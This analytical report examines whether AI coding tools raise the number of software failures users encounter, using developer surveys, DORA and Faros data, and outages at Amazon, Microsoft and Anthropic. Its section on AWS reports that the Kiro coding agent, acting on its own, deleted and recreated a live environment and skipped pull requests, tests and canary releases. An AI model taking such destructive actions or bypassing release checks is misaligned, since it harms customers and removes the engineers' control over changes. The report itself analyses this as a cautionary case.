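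Faros sells software for observing and controlling AI coding, so it has a commercial reason to find a problem. That doesn't make its data wrong, but it is a reason to read its presentation of them carefully. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes the rise in bugs per developer as "accelerating", because the figure was 9% last year and is 54% this year. The main report warns that the two samples are different and don't support precise comparisons between years.

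DX, which also sells tools for measuring engineering work, reports less alarming results in its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* (2026). DX tracks the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure needing a fix or rollback. At some companies, this rate rose or fell by as much as three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. If failures per release had risen as steeply as Faros's headline figure, a company at 4% would now be at almost 14%. According to DX, AI amplified these swings but didn't create them.

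The failure rate per release can rise simply because releases get bigger. If 4% of releases fail, and releases then carry 38% more changes of the same quality, about 5.5% will fail. DX's customers may also be unusual, as DX acknowledges that its sample leans towards companies that have invested in measuring their developers' work.

A post on bubbles.town cites records of 28 million workflows from CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, as a sign of the same "downstream chaos" that Faros found. These records come from earlier in the process and are weak evidence about users, because a failed build usually means that a check caught a fault before release. More failed builds could come from worse code, stricter tests or developers who let the automated tests find their mistakes.

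### Why the records disagree

It helps to separate three things that determine how many failures users see:

failures reaching users = changes released × defects per change × share missed

The share missed is the proportion of defects that get past every check before release. Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes containing 100 defects, and its checks miss 20% of the defects. Users then encounter 20 failures. The table shows what happens when the company adopts AI and some of these quantities rise. Demirer and colleagues found the 65% increase in pull requests, and the other increases are illustrative.

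| What changes | Failures reaching users | Failures per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| 65% more changes | 33 | 20 |
| Checks miss 30% of defects instead of 20% | 30 | 30 |
| Both of these | 50 | 30 |
| Both, and each change has 50% more defects | 74 | 45 |

In the fourth row, users meet about 2.5 times as many failures even though the AI writes code exactly as well as people did. The company's customers would notice this large increase, but a study of defects per change would not detect it. This could explain much of the apparent conflict between the open-source studies and the company records. With the 23% increase in pull requests that Chen and Stratton found in firms, users would still meet about 1.8 times as many failures.

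More pull requests can't by themselves raise the number of incidents *per pull request*, because the two numbers would grow in proportion. The ratio rises only if changes contain more defects or checking gets weaker. Volume can contribute indirectly if overloaded reviewers miss more defects.

Larger changes are probably the main reason for the increase in bugs. Faros found that the size of pull requests grew by 51% while bugs per pull request rose by 29%, so bugs per line appear to have fallen by about 15%. Incidents per pull request rose by a corrected 36%, which is also less than the growth in size. Fewer bugs per line doesn't prove that the code is better, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job, but the figures don't suggest that it is worse. Faros says it plans to test whether the increases remain after adjusting for size.

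Size alone can't explain the 243% rise in incidents per pull request. Even if defects rose in line with size, the share missed would have to rise from 20% to about 45%. The increase in unreviewed merges is far too small to account for that. If review catches half of the defects it sees, raising the share of pull requests that skip it from 10% to 13% would let only 3% more defects through. Reviewers would have to be reading the remaining pull requests much less carefully, which is possible, since people are more likely to approve large changes without reading them closely.

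The two kinds of record also cover different code. The open-source studies look at pull requests that agents opened. In Faros's data, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests, and nearly all the AI-written code came from developers who used AI tools and submitted the work themselves. The open-source studies would have counted most of that code as human-written. Both sets of findings could be correct if agents are safe on the small tasks that maintainers give them and check, while developers in companies use AI to make larger changes to complicated live systems.

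Bugs in a repository don't always cause incidents at a company. A library can contain a hundred bugs that never interrupt anyone's work, though a single wrong setting can bring down a payment system. Users also don't find the fault behind every incident. If an alarm goes off and engineers roll the release back before any customer notices, the company may log the incident the same way it would after a morning of complaints. Faros's figures don't separate these cases, so they don't show how often users were the first to discover a defect, even though monthly incidents rose 58%.

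## What surveys of developers and managers show

Incident logs rarely record whether anyone read a faulty change before release, or who first noticed the fault. The people who build software know some of this, so researchers and software companies have surveyed them. Many respondents say AI-written code is hard to check. But the share who say AI has led to more failures in live software ranges from under a tenth to almost four fifths, depending on who asked and how.

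### DORA's yearly survey

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud research programme, surveys technology workers about how their teams release software. It measures instability by asking respondents for two figures. One is the change failure rate, which DX also tracks. The other is the rework rate, the percentage of releases in the past six months that were unplanned and fixed a bug that affected users. According to RedMonk (2025), DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because the change failure rate didn't fit well with its other measures.

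In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput (how many changes a team releases and how fast). DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people in June and July of that year. This time, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput than similar people who had adopted it less, but they still reported more instability.

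The answers about rework are the most relevant to users. About 47% of respondents said that more than 16% of their recent releases were unplanned fixes for bugs that affected users. These answers are rough estimates, and as with the company incident logs, users may not have been the first to find the bugs. Only 17% of respondents put their change failure rate at or below 4%, which DX treats as the industry benchmark.

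The link between AI and instability is probably modest. DORA reported the 2025 results in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary, and the scale on its chart goes up to 0.2. With an effect of 0.2, a team whose AI adoption rose by one standard deviation would move from the middle of the instability ranking to about the 58th percentile. DORA reported the 2024 result as a percentage, so comparing the two years doesn't show whether the link has grown stronger.

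DORA's findings are also only indirectly about AI-written code. Its score for AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI at work, how much they trust it and how often they turn to it with a problem. DORA designed the score to suit any job, so a manager who uses AI to write reports can score as high as a developer who uses it to write code. People who trust AI more may check its work less, so the extra instability could come from weaker checking even if the code is no worse. DORA describes its results as comparisons between people and doesn't claim to have shown that AI causes instability. Most respondents (61%) had never used AI as an agent that works without close oversight, so the survey provides little evidence about the agents that teams use now.

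People with higher AI adoption also rated their code as better. This fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where failures rise because teams release more changes and check them less well. DORA also tested the argument that instability matters less with AI because teams can repair faults quickly. It found no sign that instability did less damage to a product's performance where AI adoption was high. However, respondents rated their own products, so the test is weak evidence about what users experienced.

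DORA doesn't appear to have published a 2026 edition of its annual report. In September 2026, the edition available for download was still Google Cloud's *2025 DORA State of AI-assisted Software Development report* (2025). DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating financial returns. According to InfoQ (2026), the guide's sample calculation has the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. DORA assumed that increase for the example and didn't measure it.

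Other writers often credit DORA with figures that come from Faros's company records. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, attributes a 242% rise in incidents per pull request to DORA's guide. A fact-checking page, *R0007/2026-03-20/C015* (2026), rates it "almost certain" that DORA found a 91% increase in review time, which is also a Faros figure. The confusion probably arose because Faros published its own data in an article about the DORA report. Readers who see the same number credited to both could easily think two independent studies agree.

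### How often developers check AI-written code

Sonar, which sells the code-checking tool SonarQube, surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025 who had used AI at work in the past year. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 73% said their teams used AI on software for customers. While 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

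A press release from Sonar (2026) calls this gap "verification debt", a phrase that Werner Vogels, Amazon Web Services' chief technology officer, used at the company's conference in December 2025. Skipping a check is like taking out a loan because it saves time now but may create more work later. However, the team that skips the check may not bear the consequences, because a user may run into the fault first.

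Both figures depend on the strong wording of the survey statements. The 96% includes everyone who didn't "completely agree" that they trust AI code to be correct, and few engineers would completely agree about a colleague's code either. When Sonar asked for a comparison, only 27% to 37% of respondents, depending on company size, agreed that AI code was of poorer quality than code written by developers.

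In the survey covered by ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'*, 48% of developers completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it, another 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed. The headline nevertheless says that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code". These figures don't measure how much unchecked code reaches users, because even code that nobody checks before committing usually goes through tests and a colleague's review before release.

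Sonar also asked whether AI had changed reviews. For code quality, 36% said their reviews had become more rigorous and 12% said they had become less so. For security, the figures were 37% and 7%. People may be reluctant to admit to careless reviewing, so the true share with weaker reviews could be higher. More rigorous reviewing may also be hard to sustain, since 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, while 27% said it takes less.

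ITPro cites a survey by Cloudsmith in which 67% of developers said they actively review code before releasing it. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 62% of technology leaders said their teams confidently release AI code without checking it by hand line by line. The surveys asked different questions, and both results can be true because a reviewer can read the risky parts closely and skim the rest. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents won't release their AI-generated code because they can't assess the risk.

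### Incidents that managers link to AI

Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026. All worked at large US and UK companies, on complicated software where failures are especially serious. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had, in the previous six months, had an incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools. Sauce Labs' *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026) reports that 80% of 400 US executives and engineering leaders had traced an incident in live software to AI-generated code.

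These percentages would be high even if AI wrote code exactly as well as people do. Suppose AI writes half of a company's code and every incident is equally likely to come from any part of it. After *n* incidents, the chance that at least one came from AI-written code is

1 − 0.5^n

If AI writes half of a company's code, and that code fails as often as the rest, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three incidents will involve AI-written code. If AI writes only a tenth of the code, the chance is 81% after 16 incidents, and a large company with many systems could easily have that many in six months. The surveys therefore show that AI-written code is now common in systems that fail, but not that it fails more often than other code.

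Surveys conflict on whether incidents have become more frequent. In Sonar's survey, 25% said AI had made outages less frequent, while only 4% of SonarQube users and 7% of other respondents said it had made them more frequent. In New Relic's survey, 78% reported more incidents, even though most rated AI code above human code at review. (New Relic's web page labels this result "78% more incidents", which could be misread as a 78% rise in incidents.) Developers used agents much more in 2026 than when Sonar did its survey, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

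The leaders in Undo's survey also had to judge whether an incident was linked to AI, and some of the incidents they linked to it may have had other causes. Undo's question covered any use of AI coding tools, which could include an agent running the wrong command as well as faulty code. When AI writes half of a program, many failures will involve its code somewhere, even if the cause was a missing requirement or a wrong setting. Diagnoses can also be wrong, and 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination, a confident but false answer, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a fault's cause.

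According to Undo, 35% of AI-generated code reaches live systems before engineers fully understand it. The figure is based on senior managers' estimates of what other people understand, and code that nobody fully understands can still have passed good tests. Undo also reports that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, but doesn't say how they divided their time before AI. In the same survey, 79% of respondents said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, though each release may contain more code.

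Sauce Labs came closer to asking about users. It found that 92% of respondents weren't confident their safeguards would catch a failure caused by AI before it reached users. This shows widespread worry, but if the 92% includes people who were fairly confident, as Sonar's 96% includes people with some trust, it exaggerates how bad they think their checks are. In the same survey, 66% said they had lowered their quality or testing standards to meet a deadline. The release-time model predicts this when delay is expensive, but companies also did it before AI. At the same time, 64% of companies are hiring more dedicated testers this year.

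### What the sponsors sell

Most of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they describe. For example, Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) says that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in live systems after passing the company's tests. Qodo, which sells code review tools, found that 21% of organisations had no automated checks to block bad code, and urged companies to invest in them.

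| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | One of its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Code checking | 1,149 developers and managers | 48% always check AI code before committing it |
| Qodo | Code review | 500 people in the US | 21% of organisations have no automated checks |
| Sauce Labs | Testing | 400 US executives and engineering leaders | 92% aren't confident in their safeguards |
| Undo | Debugging | 300 senior engineering leaders | Engineers spend more time debugging than producing code |
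| Lightrun | Debugging of live systems | 200 operations leaders | 43% of AI code needs debugging in live use |
| New Relic | Monitoring | Technology leaders | 96% consider monitoring tools essential |

A sponsor can get such results without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise. In Sonar's survey, for example, the difference between 4% and 7% is only three percentage points. But Sonar says in its report that companies without SonarQube were 80% more likely to see outages become more frequent, and on a web page that SonarQube users were 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI code. Companies that buy a checking tool probably already cared more about quality, so the tool may not explain the difference at all.

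Lightrun's 43% is hard to believe. If AI writes about half of new code, roughly a fifth of all new code would need manual debugging after release. That may be possible if debugging includes looking into minor oddities. A more specific result from the same survey is that 88% of companies need two or three manual releases to confirm that an AI-generated fix works in the live system (Knowles, 2026, *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds*). Engineers at those companies test the fix partly through live use.

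DORA's result deserves more weight than the sponsored ones. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little commercial reason to report that AI use goes with more instability. DORA also compared people with different levels of AI adoption, while most of the sponsored surveys report only how many people had a problem. Such comparisons are getting harder to make because nearly all software teams now ship AI-generated code (Cawley, 2026, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*), and questions about life before AI depend on people's memories.

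The answers also depend on the respondent's role and experience. Managers hear about outages but may not know how closely anyone read the code, while developers know how closely they read it but may never hear from an annoyed customer. In Sonar's survey of developers, 72% of respondents managed other developers, and most of those also wrote code. Among developers with up to ten years' experience, 66% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, compared with 48% of those with at least twenty years. The more experienced developers may be better at using AI, or they may be overconfident.

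### Asking the people who use the software

In Sonar's survey, 47% of developers said AI had improved users' experience, compared with 70% who said it had helped their company get products to market sooner. None of these surveys asked users about their own experience.

Users can't see whether AI wrote a program, but a researcher could ask the same people every few months how often an app had gone wrong, whether they had reported the fault and how it had affected them. Without answers from before companies adopted AI, it would be hard to tell how much of any change was due to AI. But the survey would pick up failures that neither the company's monitoring nor its complaints desk records, such as a wrong bill that a customer noticed and paid anyway.

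## Outages at large companies

Unlike surveys and incident totals, a report on a single outage can trace a fault from the change that caused it to the customers it affected. The most discussed outages of the past year were at Amazon and Microsoft. In one, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, and in another, a coding agent reportedly deleted part of a live system. Neither company accepts that AI-written code caused any of the outages, and Microsoft says AI played no part in the largest one.

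### Amazon's shop in March 2026

For about six hours on 5 March 2026, many customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account pages on Amazon's website and shopping app. More than 22,000 people reported the problem on Downdetector, a website that collects such complaints (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Most people don't report an outage when they can't buy something, so the number affected was surely far higher. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* puts it in the millions. Amazon said at the time that the cause was "a software code deployment", or release of new code.

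The Financial Times then reported that this was one of four severe incidents on the site in a single week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the newspaper, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the systems behind the shop, devoted a weekly meeting on 10 March to a "deep dive" into the failures. A briefing note for the meeting described a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 and named "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor. It also mentioned a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault damaged a large part of the site. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the second no longer mentioned AI.

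The deletion is hard to interpret. Someone may have removed an embarrassing fact, or corrected a draft that blamed AI before anyone had checked.

Amazon replied in a blog post that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also described the incidents as unrelated to each other and pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected parts of its first story.

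The briefing note and the reply can both be accurate. If an engineer asks a model what to do and then types the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept, because by its own account the engineer acted on a wrong answer from an AI tool. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and a model's summary may leave that out. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives bad advice.

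Amazon's reply doesn't contain enough to judge whether users were the de facto verifiers. It leaves out which checks the faulty release had passed, whether customers or monitoring noticed the problem first, and how engineers undid the change. It is also unclear whether the wiki incident was the six-hour outage. The remark about an error spreading too far suggests that some limit was missing, such as a staged rollout or a permission check. Such a limit would have helped whether the mistake began with a person or a model.

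### The reported sign-off rule

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell also wanted more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing such a requirement. Roytburg describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell wrote that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully in place. Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. In its public reply, Amazon mentioned only that it had updated its internal guidance.

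These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon could slow down every change to its checkout system without having a special approval rule for AI.

Extra checks on critical systems would probably work better than the reported rule. If a senior engineer had eight colleagues who each submitted five AI-assisted changes a week, approving them all at 20 minutes a change would take more than 13 hours a week, and the engineer would be tempted to skim. The rule would also rely on people admitting that they had used AI, and anyone in a hurry would have a reason not to. An engineer who had only asked a model for advice might not think the rule applied. The extra checks avoid these problems because they depend on how much damage a change could do.

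### An agent with too much access

A few weeks before the reports about the shop, the Financial Times had written about a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, involving Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises what several anonymous employees told the newspaper. Kiro was working on its own, and its fix for a problem was to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the software was running. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours. According to The Stack, a senior employee said the engineers had let the agent act without intervening and called the outcome "small but entirely foreseeable".

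Amazon describes the same event as a brief interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to see their spending. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that evidently allowed more than it should have. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption, so its own staff or monitoring probably noticed it first. Some customers may still have found the service down and tried again later, since few people need to check their spending at a particular hour.

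According to the employees, the agent bypassed the usual release checks by changing the live system directly, with no pull request, tests or canary deployment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which adds a second person's review before an agent can change the live system.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. That is true, and tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. But Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, both the deletion and the permission to delete caused the outage, so "user error" and "AI error" are each only part of the explanation.

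Loose permissions may also be more dangerous when an agent has them. Engineers can hold too much access for years without harm, because an experienced person hesitates before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it. As a hypothetical example, if an engineer took such a drastic step once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent did so once in 2,000 and handled five times as many tasks, the same permissions would cause 25 times as many accidents. No published data seems to show the real rates.

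Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about how many incidents there were. The senior employee spoke of two recent outages. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to GeekWire, the newspaper reported that Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. Both statements would be true if the second incident affected a part of Amazon other than AWS, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

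### Microsoft 365 and a defect from July

Microsoft has published much more about the outage that hit Microsoft 365, its package of email and office services, on 12 November 2026. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service, couldn't reach their mailboxes. The outage lasted almost 24 hours and affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Information Age, 2026) puts the number of affected accounts in the millions. Those affected included government agencies, and Britain's National Health Service lost access to email and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service.

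Microsoft said the next day that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. It didn't say in that statement whether anyone had used an AI tool to write the faulty code. The case is still a useful comparison because it shows how far a defect can get at a company with careful release procedures and no agent acting on the live system.

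Microsoft introduced the defect in July when it updated Windows on its gateway servers, which carry connections to Exchange Online and many other services. The update fixed an earlier problem and passed load tests, in which engineers send a server large amounts of artificial traffic. No problems appeared during the staged release, which took several weeks, or during more than three months of worldwide use.

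The fault was a form of lock contention. A lock lets only one process at a time use a shared piece of data, and the others have to wait. This can make a more powerful server fail where a less powerful one would not. Suppose, for illustration, that each request needs one millisecond of processor time and holds the lock for a fiftieth of that. The lock can then serve at most 50,000 requests a second. A server with 16 cores, the parts of a processor that work side by side, runs out of processing power at 16,000 requests a second, when the lock is busy only a third of the time. A server with 64 cores has enough power for 64,000 requests a second, so it reaches the lock's limit before it runs out of processing power. Requests then pile up and use more and more memory.

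Microsoft's load tests had focused on older, weaker hardware with fewer cores, which hid this defect. Testing on weak machines is often sensible, since they are normally the first to have problems. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the test traffic also differed from real traffic.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026, final version of 20 November) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. The preliminary report put the lost capacity at nearly 14% of the servers. That left each remaining server with about 16% more work, before counting the Teams traffic.

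When a server stopped responding, the network sent its traffic to healthy ones, as designed, and the extra load made those fail too. Each remaining server has twice its normal load when half are down, and five times when 80% are down. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them.

The table combines times from Information Age, Office Watch and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

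| Time from the start of the outage | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 hours before | Teams traffic moved to the Exchange gateways, and a few servers later began to fail |
| 0 | Engineers received a high-priority alert |
| Under 2 hours | More than 80% of gateway servers had stopped responding |
| 3 hours | Engineers worked out that failed servers, and not extra traffic, were overloading the rest |
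| 5 hours 40 minutes | Restarts and other attempts had not worked |
| 15 hours | Engineers began installing a fix |
| 22 hours | Webmail was back to normal worldwide |
| 23 hours 50 minutes | The outage ended |

Microsoft's monitoring detected the outage as soon as it began, so customers were probably not the first to notice. Microsoft first notified them about 20 minutes after the widespread failures started, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Monitoring helped much less in finding the cause. It showed overloaded servers, which looked like a surge in demand, and engineers needed three hours to rule that out.

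A check before release could probably have found this defect with reasonable effort. Microsoft had servers with many cores, and it describes the three conditions as within its normal operating range, so a load test on the newer machines at the heaviest normal traffic might well have triggered the fault. The company couldn't have tested every combination of hardware and traffic, but email for nearly every customer passes through these gateways, which justifies testing each type of server they run on. An alarm, rather than customers, detected the defect, but it took their traffic to set the alarm off.

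### Why Microsoft couldn't simply go back

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said that the company's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier. Constantin quotes him listing those tools as rollback, feature flags and "flighting", Microsoft's word for staged rollouts.

Rollbacks, feature flags and staged releases work best in the days after a release. After three months, going back to the version from before the change would also remove every later repair, including security fixes, and the old version may no longer work with the systems around it. Engineers usually delete a flag once everyone has the new code, and staged releases no longer help at that point.

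Engineers also have to know which change to reverse. They normally suspect whatever changed last, and here the most recent changes were the maintenance and the move of Teams traffic, both harmless without the July defect. Finding the faulty change gets harder as companies release more. A company whose agents produce 50 changes a day would have released more than 4,500 others in the three months after a faulty one.

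Microsoft's engineers wrote a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. The waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, so the engineers brought them back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

The repair did not undo all the harm. Microsoft found no business email that was permanently lost, but some messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received delivery failure notices. Microsoft's security software also took longer than usual to remove malicious emails that had already reached inboxes.

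### Emergency patches in November 2026

Other outages disrupted airlines, workplaces and online banking over the next few days, up to 17 November. Several security experts and US officials suspected a shared background cause. AI tools now find security flaws quickly and cheaply, so companies have far more patches to install and less time to test each one. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption".

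Yuval Itzchakov, the technology chief of A Security, said outages can happen when companies install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change parts that everything else depends on, such as the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, said that AI helps companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities and that when they install so many patches, some cause problems.

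An update with more fixes is more likely to break something, even if each fix is as safe as before. If each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a particular company, an update with 60 fixes has about a 6% chance of causing trouble there, and one with 1,200 has about a 70% chance. Software makers often bundle fixes, so a customer may be unable to install the urgent ones without the rest.

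Rolling back a security patch is also riskier than rolling back an ordinary update, because it reopens the hole, and by then attackers may have compared the old and new versions to find it. In the release-time model, an unpatched hole means a very high daily cost of delay, so even a careful company will test for less time. Users who run into a faulty patch are then doing some of the testing, but a longer test would have left them exposed to attack.

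Hurried or badly staged security updates caused outages before AI sped up the search for flaws. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world without first trying it on a small group. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 90 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The evidence that patches caused the November outages is weak. A Reuters story in The Straits Times said the causes remained unclear, and none of the experts it named tied a particular outage to a particular patch. Several of those experts work for firms that sell security services. Bank executives came closest to making that link when they said they were rushing to fix patches after an outage disrupted online banking that week. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told a House committee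 on 18 November that there was no indication so far that the outages were related.

Clayton's statement doesn't rule out the experts' explanation. Two banks could each rush to install a different patch and suffer separate failures, with no attacker or shared fault. The outages would be unrelated for an intelligence official's purposes, even though AI had made both more likely.

Microsoft's outage, the best documented of the group, doesn't fit the explanation well. The company tested the July update under load and released it over several weeks. A slower release would have made no difference unless the tests had also used better hardware.

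Companies may do best to rush fewer patches. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck said that researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. A company could install patches for those within hours and put the rest through its normal tests. But it can't be sure which flaws attackers will use next, and fast patching may be one reason the share is so low.

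AI can contribute to an outage even when a person writes the code. A model can find a flaw that a person then repairs, and the patch can fail and cause an outage because nobody had time to test it. A count of defects in AI-written code would not include that outage.

### What an outage can show about AI

A single well-documented outage can show that a kind of failure is possible and where a check might have stopped it. If the employees' account of the Kiro case is right, an agent with loose permissions can bypass every check a company applies to code. One such case is enough to justify tightening permissions, even if these accidents are rare.

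Case reports can't show how often AI causes outages. Reporters rarely cover releases that go well, and they are more likely to cover a failure if AI may be involved. GeekWire notes that many outlets picked up the Kiro story as an example of the risks of AI agents. Without the possible link to AI, an hours-long fault in a tool for checking cloud bills would have attracted little attention.

Amazon's figures for its shop show how little a few cases reveal. The Financial Times counted four severe incidents, and Amazon says that one involved AI tools. Assuming that these are the same incidents and that AI tools play some part in half of all changes, there is a 31% chance that at most one of four incidents would involve the tools if they make no difference to the risk. If they double the risk of a change, the chance is still 11%. This is slight evidence against a doubling, but it comes nowhere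 near ruling it out.

A company's full records could answer the question much better. Amazon has said that it sees no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes The Register, a technology news site, which asked Amazon after the March reports whether it stood by that statement. Amazon did, but provided no data that would let anyone else check it. The briefing note's claim of a trend also came without public figures, so both the claim and the denial rest on records that only Amazon can see.

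Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon makes AI coding tools and has urged its own engineers to use them, so it would rather blame a permission setting. Employees who resent that pressure may be quick to blame the tool, and their accounts are hard to check because they are anonymous. The two sides may both be honest, since each can emphasize the cause that suits it when an outage has several necessary causes.

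Early explanations are also unreliable. On 13 November, Microsoft traced its outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade. Two days later it blamed the July update and said that an unrelated issue had taken some servers out of service. In its final report, it attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance. Microsoft had ruled out AI in the first statement, before finishing its review. The denial may well have been correct, but one made that early deserves about as little weight as an anonymous accusation.

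To settle such a dispute, a company would have to publish the history of the faulty change, including which lines a model wrote, what an engineer asked it to do, who approved the result, which tests ran, and whether an alarm or a customer revealed the fault first. Companies seldom release this much, partly because it could help attackers or people who want to sue. The EU's new product liability rules will let courts order companies to disclose some of it, but they would rarely cover a day without email or a failed checkout.

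## Defects that users and outsiders found first

Anthropic has published some of this history for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so the product shows what happens when a company relies heavily on AI-written code and its customers start to complain. Two other cases are useful comparisons. AI agents translated Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one language to another in 11 days. People who can't program have built thousands of web apps by describing them to a model, and some of these apps expose private data without their users noticing.

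### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users said that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model and the servers that run it were working normally. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic engineers lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model thinks, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Their tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and a notice in the program explained the change. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reminded them that they could raise the setting, but most didn't, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. The lower setting was a deliberate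 trade-off rather than a bug, but Anthropic misjudged what customers would prefer. It could probably have learned their preference from a much smaller group.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. To make resuming cheaper, engineers wanted to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Some also reached usage limits sooner than expected, probably because the bug stopped the program from reusing text it had already processed.

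This bug got past human and AI reviewers, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code in their daily work. An unrelated experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce. A change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

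Users were probably the de facto verifiers in this case. A test could have started a session, moved the clock forward by an hour and checked that the reasoning was still there two turns later. Such a test is easy to write once somebody thinks of it. Error counts would not have revealed the bug, since the program kept running, but comparing how much text each version reprocessed during a staged rollout might have.

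Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the related repositories, and Opus 4.6 didn't. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, after the fix, so it couldn't have spared customers the bug. One success on a known bug is also little evidence of how many false alarms the reviewer would raise.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

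A small drop in a model's success rate is hard for anyone to detect. If the rate falls from 70% to 67%, a company needs about 3,800 test runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. A user who gives the model ten tasks a day would see about one extra failure every three days and couldn't distinguish that from bad luck.

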